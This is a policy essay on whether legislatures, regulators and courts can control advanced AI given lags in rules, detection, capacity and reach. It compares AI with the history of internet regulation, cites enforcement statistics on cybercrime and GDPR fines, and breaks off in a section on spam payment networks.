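# Whether Society Can Control Advanced AI When Law and Enforcement Lag Behind Technology

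## What it means to control AI, and four ways law can fall behind

Societal control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of public institutions, mainly legislatures, regulators and courts, to set limits on AI, find out when someone breaks them, and correct or stop the conduct. These institutions focus much of their attention on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. They also focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

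Governments have begun to legislate on advanced AI, although many people doubt they can control it, pointing out that law has struggled to govern the internet and that AI moves faster. Four laws bind frontier developers now or will soon. The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate their providers, order changes and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act will put similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*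 (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Four abilities, and how much of each is enough

A government that controls an activity can set a limit, detect a breach, correct it, and stop the activity if correction fails. The EU AI Act covers all four on paper. Its duties on providers set the limits. The Commission can detect breaches by requesting documents and getting access to models to evaluate them. It can require corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 provides fewer ways to correct a breach or stop the activity. The main duties listed in Goodwin's *California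 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) are to publish frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and nearly all of these serve detection.

To use such powers, a regulator needs technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support as well as legal authority, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that draws on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The Commission has the authority, but whether it has enough of the rest depends on particular offices and budgets.

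None of this requires perfect compliance. People break speed limits and tax laws every day, yet few would conclude that governments have no control over driving or taxation. The same article reports that estimated deaths in the United States from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The remaining number is dreadful, but public rules brought about a drop of some ten thousand deaths a year.

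According to the article, controls that arrive late and then catch up are good enough only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. So the amount of control that counts as meaningful depends on the harm. A regulator that finds most unlabelled synthetic videos within a month is useful, but the same detection rate would be inadequate for models that help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A workable test is whether the risk of discovery and correction is high enough to change what developers do, and whether the combined harm from the breaches that slip through can still be undone.

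### Four lags

When people complain that the law has fallen behind AI, they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes no rule exists yet. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, because it addressed systems designed for specific purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) describes how this gap remained a problem for negotiators until the last weeks of talks in December 2023. Such rule lag can last many years. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Arizona State University law professor Gary Marchant recalled that some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

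A detection lag occurs when a rule exists but nobody can tell whether companies follow it. The EU built one into its timetable. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or fine anyone until a year later. The problem is worse with soft law, meaning codes, standards and commitments that no court enforces directly. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised.

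Regulators may also face a capacity lag, where they know of breaches but lack the people to act on them. Writing for the Technology Liberation Front in 2018, Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, quoted a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the hundreds of "rogue" clinics then selling stem cell treatments. The official said the agency did not have "the bandwidth to go after all of them at once." The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may be heading for a similar lag. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

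The last of the four is a reach lag, in which the offender is somewhere the regulator's orders have no force. Thierer argues that "evasive entrepreneurs" will often move to places that treat them more kindly, which makes a crackdown at home backfire. Because he gives no count of such moves, his essay shows that they are possible but not how common they are.

Thierer, like many writers, calls all of these cases the pacing problem, but they involve different problems. The FDA knew about the clinics but was short of staff, and a faster legislature would not have fixed that. In nanotechnology the gap was a missing statute, which hiring more inspectors would not have filled. Thierer's account of the US government's case against Microsoft is harder to classify. A rule existed, the government believed Microsoft had broken it, and the company was well within the government's reach, but the case ran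 from the late 1990s into the 2000s, and by then competing browsers had changed the market. It fits best as a capacity lag, if capacity includes legal powers to act before a case ends as well as staff, skill and money.

The capacity and detection lags together cause much of the enforcement gap, the difference between how often someone breaks a law and how often anyone acts on a violation. A government can have this gap even when its laws are up to date.

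### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

In its narrow sense, the pacing problem is that technology changes faster than legislators can write or revise laws. Marchant gave an influential account of it in 2011. Larry Downes, whom Thierer quotes, had made a similar point in 2009, writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. If the problem is a mismatch of speeds, governments can speed up oversight or slow down the technology. Verfassungsblog's essay argues for keeping both options open, but notes that slowing down meets far more political and industry opposition.

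The British scholar David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He starts from the premise, quoted at length in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know it has or will have harmful effects and can still change it to avoid them. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, a government could change course easily but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

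Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Seventy years later everyone could see the effects, but they were very hard to change. The reason is entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first, so that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the people who profit from a technology organise to defend it.

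Even instant legislation would not resolve the dilemma. Writing rules sooner closes the rule lag, but lawmakers then know less about the technology they are regulating. Both halves of the dilemma affected the AI Act within three years. Its drafters acted early, in 2021, and did not anticipate large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. When negotiators set out to add rules for such models in 2023, the companies that made them were large enough to lobby to stay outside the Act's scope.

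The historical record refutes the dilemma in its literal form, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades, and pollution control generally. One reason for these successes is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine burns fuel and emits gases that chemists already understand, so regulators need not wait to learn what the harm will be. Some AI harms, such as fraud, are similarly familiar. But the article also lists kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities," which is a fair description of a general-purpose model.

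Collingridge proposed that people stop trying to predict and instead favour decisions that are easy to correct, or corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with these remedies.

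Croy raises the serious objection that corrigibility costs money, and a government cannot know how much of it to buy without some ability to predict. In 1908, nobody could have predicted air pollution from cars or estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy concludes that most technologies are neither completely unpredictable nor hopelessly entrenched, that prediction improves gradually, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. That seems right for AI in 2026, because legislators already know enough to name some of the harms they want reported, which nobody could do for the car in 1908.

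### How much AI changes while a law takes effect

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, runs each AI agent on every task six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

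Suppose a law takes effect twelve months after it is signed. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 3.3 times in that period. Models would then handle tasks about ten times as long as they could when the law was signed. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours, based on METR's newer and harder tasks. A year at the same pace would raise that to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

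The result holds up reasonably well against what critics have found. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6 months would mean that horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold a year. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. However, the best models passed that easier range some time ago.

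A model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous, or able to do every job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they have clear instructions and answers a computer can score, and that agents do worse on messier work.

Legislatures differ a good deal in how much of this change occurs before they can enforce a law. California's senators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect three months later, in less than one doubling. Legislators had a head start from SB 1047, a stricter version that the governor had vetoed the year before. The EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021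 to enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The 3.6-month figure describes recent models and doesn't apply to that whole period. But even at the slower rate METR first estimated in March 2025, a doubling about every seven months, the period spans nine doublings, or roughly a five-hundredfold change.

How much this matters depends on what the rule refers to. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally well to a model that can work through an hour-long task and to one that can manage a month-long one. A rule that relies on a particular test becomes outdated much faster, because the test stops giving reliable results as models improve. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and by November it was using harder ones. If a regulator had written the older tasks into law that spring, the rule would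 have been valid, but the regulator would have had no reliable way to tell whether it covered the newest models.

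## Testing the argument that AI will escape the law as the internet did

People who doubt that governments can control advanced AI often argue from the history of the internet. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Law failed to control the internet.
2. It failed because of the technology. Copying cost almost nothing, users could hide, and suppliers could serve a country from outside its borders.
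3. Advanced AI has the same features.
4. AI also changes faster and can act without a person directing each step, and it has no offsetting features that make control easier.
5. So law will fail to control advanced AI.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If law controlled the internet to a useful degree, or failed for reasons that had little to do with the technology, the comparison gives no grounds for pessimism about AI, though AI might still prove uncontrollable for other reasons.

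### Why people thought the internet was beyond the law

In February 1996 the United States enacted a telecommunications law with penalties for indecent speech online. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, responded with a famous manifesto, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He told governments that they lacked "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear." He argued, without offering evidence, that states coerce people through their bodies, which online identities lack; that anyone can copy anything without limit at no cost; and that border guard posts would stop working once devices that carry data were everywhere.

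The legal scholars David Johnson and David Post argued in *Law And Borders* (1996) that law depends on territory for four reasons: a government has power over the people within its borders, most effects of an act fall nearby, the people affected are the ones with a right to make the rules, and a border warns travellers that different rules apply. They argued that the internet undermines all four, and they gave three practical reasons why national control would fail.

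Johnson and Post gave three reasons why territorial governments would struggle to regulate the internet. First, governments had too few resources to inspect the volume of messages crossing their borders, and US customs officials had already stopped asking people to declare the value of material they sent by modem. Second, users could reconfigure a connection to appear to be in another country, and the owner of a website could move it to a machine elsewhere without changing its name. Third, no territory had the best claim to make the rules. Minnesota's attorney general had asserted a right to regulate foreign gambling sites because Minnesotans could reach them, but Johnson and Post replied that the same reasoning would let Singapore or Iraq regulate American websites.

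They proposed that governments treat cyberspace as a separate place and largely defer to the rules its users and system operators made. They predicted that control would prove futile, "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce." This prediction is testable because a country that trades heavily and still controls its internet would count against it.

### Goldsmith's reply and Post's rejoinder

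The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) that online acts, like telephone calls and letters, involve real people in one territory dealing with, or harming, real people in another, so cyberspace was not a separate place. Courts had long allowed states to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. For example, the US Supreme Court had applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England.

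Goldsmith answered the worry about Iraq by distinguishing between writing a law and enforcing it. A country can generally enforce its laws only against people who are present or have assets there, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment, and people it can extradite. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. So most governments can't enforce their laws against most people who put up a website.

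The same limits protect a supplier who deliberately moves offshore. Goldsmith's answer was indirect regulation. A state that cannot reach the foreign supplier can penalise users at home, require internet service providers to screen material, or regulate the hardware and software that receive it. Some people will get round these measures, but he held that regulation is effective if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to reduce it to an acceptable level. He conceded that these tools would not definitively solve the problem of suppliers who relocate to a safe haven. He also argued that a greater volume of transactions meant more harm, which gave governments more reason to act. American authorities had rarely enforced their laws on telephone betting, and internet gambling was making them take the subject seriously. That example shows that governments made more effort, but not that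 gambling fell.

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, replied that Goldsmith had ignored scale. He asked readers to imagine a map with a point of light for every event, anywhere, that has an effect in Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would cluster around Singapore. In 1950 more would lie abroad, but a reader could still roughly make out the borders. A map of online events in 2002 would have lights scattered across the globe. He argued that rules designed for occasional cross-border disputes may stop making sense when nearly every transaction crosses a border.

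His best evidence was a copyright case from 1995. A subscriber to the internet provider Netcom had posted texts by the founder of the Church of Scientology to a discussion group, and Netcom's computers had automatically copied and forwarded them. Copyright law made unauthorised copying unlawful whether or not the copier knew about it. Applied strictly, that rule would have made the operator of every server that passed on the messages liable. The judge, Ronald Whyte, found this unworkable and held that Netcom was not directly liable.

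The case supports Post's claim that old rules can fail at a new scale. It gives much less support to the claim that law cannot cope, since an ordinary court noticed the problem and adjusted the rule. Germany's parliament made a similar adjustment by statute, making access providers liable only if they knew of illegal content and failed to use reasonable technical means to block it. Post's deeper objection was that if any state may regulate whatever affects it, people online live under rules made by governments they never chose. That is a serious argument about whether states should regulate the internet, but it doesn't show that they can't.

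### Software design and the companies in between

Johnson and Post had assumed that the internet would always work the same way regardless of location. Goldsmith answered that filtering and identification technology was already changing this, and that governments could regulate the design of hardware and software. Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, argued that the design was itself a form of regulation, whether or not a government influenced it. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), he explained that online behaviour had been hard to regulate because the internet's basic protocols move data without checking who sent it or what it contains. But companies were already adding systems to identify users and rate content, mostly for commercial reasons, which would make regulation much easier.

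Lessig's main example was America Online (AOL), then a large online service. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) quotes his description of it. AOL's software gave each member up to five screen names, limited a member's audience to 23 people, and let the company trace what members did in its own areas. Members could not break these rules, though no legislature had made them. A government that cannot police users directly can therefore press for designs that make policing easier, which Lessig called regulating "the regulability" of the network. Post accepted this description and objected only to Lessig's remedy, which was to make decisions about design collectively, through politics. Post trusted individuals and companies to choose among competing designs.

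In their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Goldsmith and the law professor Tim Wu then collected cases of states doing what Goldsmith had predicted. They found that states usually worked through intermediaries, as James Gannon recounts in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* (2007). Cable owners, telephone companies, internet providers and card companies stand between publishers and readers, and most of them have local offices and assets. The operators of SeaLand, an offshore platform, tried to sell web hosting outside every country's jurisdiction, but they still needed card companies to take their customers' payments and telephone and satellite companies to carry their data.

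China is the harder test because it meets the condition in Johnson and Post's prediction by trading with the whole world, yet it still filters its internet. Users evade the filters with software that masks their location, or with code words such as "cabbage" for democracy. Goldsmith and Wu argued that the filters succeed anyway because they put any democratic movement "at a major competitive disadvantage." This is strong evidence that a trading nation can control what its people do online. But it is an uncomfortable precedent, since a democracy would not want to use many of the same tools.

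### The Yahoo case as a test

A dispute in Paris in 2000 tested most of these claims. Two French associations, an anti-racism group and a Jewish students' group, sued Yahoo because users in France could see auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Displaying such objects in France was a crime. On 22 May the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France, and Yahoo replied that no technical means existed for it to comply fully.

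The court appointed three experts, among them Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. They estimated that Yahoo could correctly place about 70% of French users, and the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) gives their reasoning. Members of the French association of internet providers served 87% of people who went online from home. About 21% of connections came through providers whose addresses did not identify the user as French, and taking the other 79% of that 87% gives roughly 69%. AOL's customers were among those Yahoo could not correctly place, because their connections seemed to come from Virginia.

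Two of the experts thought that asking the remaining users to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90%. Cerf pointed out that people could lie, and that the question would burden users worldwide because of one French order. The judge also had evidence that Yahoo was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it could evidently recognise many of them, and that anyone who bought an item had to give a delivery address. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day.

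Both sides usually oversimplify what happened next. In early 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items associated with hate groups, but said its reasons were independent of the French orders. It had also sued in California, where a district judge ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevented American courts from enforcing the orders. The same judge found that a copy of *Mein Kampf* and coins and stamps bearing swastikas were still on sale. On appeal, in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ordered the dismissal of Yahoo's suit without deciding whether the orders were enforceable. By then the French court had not imposed any penalty, and the associations said they would not seek one if Yahoo maintained its current level of compliance.

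Yahoo could locate most of its users after all, and most of the conduct France objected to stopped, but nobody can prove that the order was the cause. France's leverage came from Yahoo's business there, including a subsidiary in Paris. Goldsmith likewise argued in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a newspaper article on the order, that large sites with a presence in many countries must obey local law, while France could do nothing directly to a provider with no presence there. Yahoo's business in France also partly answers Post's point about consent. *Yahoo and Democracy on the Internet* argues that a company doing extensive business in France is properly subject to the laws that French voters have chosen.

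The sceptics were right that one country's rules could restrict people elsewhere. Yahoo changed its policy for the whole American site, so Americans lost the auctions as well. The same had happened in December 1995, when Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over pornography. CompuServe had no way to block the discussion groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. Both outcomes were nearly the opposite of Barlow's prediction that governments would be powerless over the internet.

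### Did the technology outrun the law, or did governments stand back?

Even where the internet did go largely unregulated, the technology may not have been the reason. A government largely built the internet. The experts in the Yahoo case noted that its core protocols were defined between 1973 and 1980 under the control of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Barlow nonetheless called cyberspace "an act of nature" and told governments that they could not build it like a public construction project.

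The US government also kept some power over the internet's root, the central directory that computers rely on to turn a site's name into a numerical address. In the late 1990s Jon Postel, the engineer who administered the root, persuaded most of the network's other administrators to redirect it to his own server. According to Gannon, the standoff lasted a week and ended when senior White House officials threatened serious legal consequences.

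Critics of the phrase "law lag" draw on this history to argue that it suggests legislators fell behind, when often they decided not to act. According to the legal blog Balkinization (2018), Goldsmith's later work described America's hands-off approach as an agenda of "commercial non-regulation" that greatly helped large US firms. Over the same years, authoritarian governments became adept at controlling the technology. Lessig had argued more generally in 2000 that when government steps aside, the people who write the software make the choices, for their own reasons.

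The criticism applies to AI law too. California's governor chose to veto SB 1047, and EU legislators chose to have the duties on general-purpose models take effect a year before the power to enforce them. Neither delay happened because technology was moving too fast for anyone to draft a rule.

Critics who call the law's delay a political choice can overstate their case. The drafters of the AI Act overlooked large language models in 2021 because they failed to foresee them. The internet's protocols did make it hard to identify people, and a government that had wanted to regulate in 1996 would have had to deal with that difficulty. A rough way to tell a choice from a lag is to ask whether legislators had a workable proposal before them at the time. If they did, and someone with influence opposed it, the delay was at least partly political, and faster drafting would not have prevented it.

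### What changes when the subject is AI

The comparison fits some kinds of AI much better than others. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. Once the model is public, nobody can recall the copies. No company can check the identity of someone who runs the model at home or refuse their requests, and the developer may be in a country that ignores foreign orders. Most of what Johnson and Post said in 1996 about information is true of these models.

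A hosted model is closer to AOL. The developer keeps the parameters on computers it controls or rents, and users send it requests. The developer can ask users who they are, keep records, refuse certain requests and close accounts, and a government can order it to do any of these things. Users can still lie about their location, and a foreign company can still offer the service across a border. But the developer sees every request, which the designers of the internet's protocols never did.

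Governments also have some advantages with AI that they lacked with the early internet. Few companies can train the most capable models, and those companies have offices, staff and paying customers, much as Yahoo had in France. Training also takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are much harder to move or hide than a website. These advantages may not last for any particular capability. If a dangerous ability needs a frontier developer's resources this year but only a modest budget three years later, governments can use the law to control it firmly only during those three years.

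The speed of AI progress makes it harder for the law to control. The Paris court took about seven months from complaint to final order and gave Yahoo three more to comply. That delay made little difference to an auction of old medals, but AI models could change a great deal in ten months. METR estimates that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about sevenfold in ten months, so an order directed at one generation of models could take effect on a quite different one.

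Autonomy is a problem for Goldsmith's argument, which depends on real people with something to lose. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, has no assets, and a fine cannot deter it. Usually a person or company set it running and someone owns the computer it runs on, so there is still somebody to whom the law can apply. The difficult cases are those in which the agent does something its operator neither intended nor noticed. The Netcom case raised a similar problem, because a machine made unlawful copies that nobody had chosen to make. If courts excuse the operator, nobody is held responsible for the harm, but if they hold every operator strictly liable, the rule may be as unworkable as the one Judge Whyte rejected.

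The possibility of irreversible harm weakens the optimistic case most. Goldsmith's standard, that a rule works if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough, suits harms that add up. A filter that stops 90% of French visitors from reaching an auction of Nazi memorabilia achieves most of its purpose. But suppose twenty groups try to use AI to make a dangerous pathogen, and controls have an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance of stopping all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A 90% success rate would be excellent for most laws, but for harms like this it is close to useless without further defences.

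Given these differences, the claim that AI shares the internet's features is largely true of open-weight models but largely false of hosted frontier models. The claim that AI has no offsetting features is false as stated. Whether these features outweigh AI's speed, autonomy and irreversibility depends on the harm. For catastrophic misuse of a model that anyone can download, the pessimists currently have the stronger argument.

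### What evidence would decide the matter

All four premises are at least partly empirical, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law failed to control the internet | Illegal activity stays at about the same level after enforcement | It falls and stays down, compared with similar activity that no authority acted against |
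| The technology caused the failure | Countries with very different policies get similar results | Countries using the same technology get different results, in line with their laws and budgets |
| AI has the same features | Harmful uses run mainly on open-weight models, or move abroad soon after a country restricts a service | Harmful uses depend on hosted models from a few companies that courts can reach |
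| AI is harder to control, with nothing to offset this | Serious harm usually comes before an authority can trace and stop it | Authorities trace agents to a responsible person in time, and frontier training stays limited to a few companies |

Testing the first premise requires figures for particular kinds of illegal activity, because a few famous cases cannot show how often enforcement worked. There is already a good deal of evidence on the second. China and the United States used the same protocols but ended up with very different levels of control, so technology alone cannot explain how much control a country had. The evidence on the last two premises will keep changing as models become cheaper to train and copy, so a regulator would have to collect it repeatedly.

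A regulator has to decide how much control is enough for each kind of harm before it can judge its own figures, because it cannot find that level by measurement.

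## Measuring how well law has been enforced online

To test the claim that law failed to control the internet, researchers need to know how large the enforcement gap is. They have tried to measure how often the law is enforced against criminals who attack or defraud people online and against companies that mishandle personal data, and they found very low rates for both. But a low rate doesn't prove that enforcement failed, since a crime might decline even if police arrest only one offender in a thousand, or persist even if they arrest many. Other researchers have therefore measured how illegal trades changed after someone acted against them.

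### How many online crimes lead to an arrest

*To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way, estimates that police made about three arrests for every thousand cybercrimes that Americans reported in 2016.

The researchers had to estimate the number of arrests from incomplete records. State and local police recorded 581 arrests for hacking in 2016, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI no longer published a separate figure for computer crime, so the researchers assumed it had made about as many arrests as in 2014 and 2015, when it reported 105 and 49. They put the total at between 871 and 927. (The parts add up to between 881 and 937, which makes no practical difference.) Dividing 927 by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received that year gives the published rate of 0.31%. Since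 perhaps one victim in six reports a cybercrime, the researchers suggested that the true rate might be closer to 0.05%.

Both the arrest count and the complaint count are doubtful. Eoyang and colleagues counted at most 193,700 of the complaints as serious attempts to breach someone's accounts or systems, and dividing by that number raises the rate to nearly 0.5%. The state and local arrests include only those for hacking, while many of the complaints concern fraud, so a local arrest for online fraud is left out even though the victim's complaint is counted. The adjustment for unreported crime is even rougher, because victims of different crimes may report them at very different rates.

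The report compares its result with the share of crimes that American police clear, about 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. This exaggerates the difference, because a clearance rate counts crimes for which police arrested at least one person, so the arrest of one burglar can clear twenty burglaries. Third Way's rate counts arrests, so catching a hacker who attacked a thousand people adds only one. The rate therefore can't show how likely police are to eventually catch a particular offender. Still, even if the true number of arrests were ten times higher, the rate would be only about 3%. The FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had referred using IC3 complaints.

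The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) explains why a reliable newer rate would be hard to calculate. About a third of American law enforcement agencies, including the police in New York and Los Angeles, sent no data to the FBI's detailed crime database in 2021 and 2022. Officers also miscoded many incidents. In 2022 they recorded "cyberspace" as the location of 32 rapes and 72 simple assaults, although the rules do not allow that code for either crime. Trends are also unreliable because the number of agencies reporting has changed. The 2016 figure for hacking arrests drew on 6,849 state and local agencies, while 12,515 submitted data in 2022, so recorded arrests could have risen steeply without any change in police work.

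IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the previous year's total at 859,532 complaints. To match even the 2016 ratio, police would have had to make about 3,100 arrests in 2025. But complaints are a poor guide to how much crime grew, since they also rise when more victims learn that IC3 exists. The loss figure includes only what victims chose to report, and companies hit by ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, often leave out the cost of lost business.

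IC3 also counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364, about 2% of the total, with losses of more than $893 million. The average loss was roughly $40,000 per complaint, about twice the average for all complaints. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the AI figure a minimum, which is plausible because victims can mention AI only if they recognise it, and a good voice clone is hard to recognise. Some victims may also blame AI wrongly. The complaints show that AI already features in expensive frauds, but not how many of those frauds would have succeeded without it.

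An arrest rate also leaves out enforcement that doesn't require an arrest. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to stop suspicious transfers handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft. It froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). However, the team handled fewer than four cases for every thousand complaints, and the money it froze equaled about 3% of all reported losses.

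### How many data protection cases end in a fine

Companies are much easier to find than hackers, so regulators ought to do better against them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, lets a national authority in each member state investigate and fine companies. *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis by the privacy group noyb, which brings many such cases itself, found that an average of 1.3% of cases before these authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

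Rates vary widely around the average. Slovakia's authority fined someone in 6.84% of its cases, more than 200 times the Dutch authority's rate of 0.03% under the same regulation. Ireland looks like one of the weakest enforcers by number of fines, with a rate of only 0.26%. But it looks like the toughest by value, since its fines averaged about €476 million a year, by far the most in Europe. The total is so high because Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have offices in Ireland and the Irish authority leads on many of the biggest cases.

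The 1.3% figure measures how often authorities fine companies, so it can't show how often they get a company to correct what it did. An authority may persuade a company to comply without fining it. The figure is also limited because a case is not a proven breach, and some complaints are unfounded. By noyb's own account, most cases drag on for years before the authority closes them with a settlement or rejects them.

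The group also points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 but only 378 data protection fines, from 15,128 complaints. The comparison is weak because nobody knows how many Spaniards drove too fast. But some breaches of data protection law are about as simple to establish as speeding. An authority can use much the same procedure every time to check whether a company answered a customer's request for their data, or whether its website has an unlawful cookie banner.

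Some authorities reply that they could decide more cases sooner if they had more money and staff, which is a claim of capacity lag in the terms used earlier. noyb answers that budgets grew by as much as 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority's budget rose 62% without a significant increase in fines. This is decent evidence that money was not the only constraint. The extra money may still have been useful, since the authority may have spent it on a growing caseload, guidance or large investigations that had not yet ended. noyb is also hardly neutral, as it credits its own legal actions with €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that European authorities imposed up to 2023.

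By January 2026, European fines had reached a total of about €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion. Ireland had reportedly collected almost none of its share because the companies were still appealing. The courts may still make them pay, but the delay weakens the penalty because a company can use the money in the meantime and treat the legal question as open. Some fines under Britain's online safety law have also gone unpaid. Claims of strict enforcement that cite billions in fines should therefore also give the amount collected.

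None of these figures measures whether companies now handle personal data lawfully. In a noyb survey of people who work in data protection, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. These are opinions about what managers would do. To find out what enforcement achieves, researchers have to count offences before and after an enforcement action, and the best evidence of that kind comes from cybercrime.

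### Cutting off the payments behind spam

Most work against spam email has focused on blocking messages. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) instead traced everything a spammer needs to make money from a message, in order to find the step with the fewest substitutes.

The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites, grouped similar pages and picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and learned which bank had received the money for 76 of them.

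Such a business would be hard to police country by country. To follow every step of one order, placed through an email advertising Viagra, an investigator would have needed help from six governments. The site's domain name came from a Russian registrar, a machine in China directed visitors to the site, and a machine in Brazil delivered the page. The payment page came from Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

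Just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Domain sales were also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar selling almost 40% of the names, but the banks were a better target because they were harder to replace. Spammers could buy domain names in bulk for less than a dollar each and rent new hosting on demand, while a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but they found only one bank that was not already on the list.

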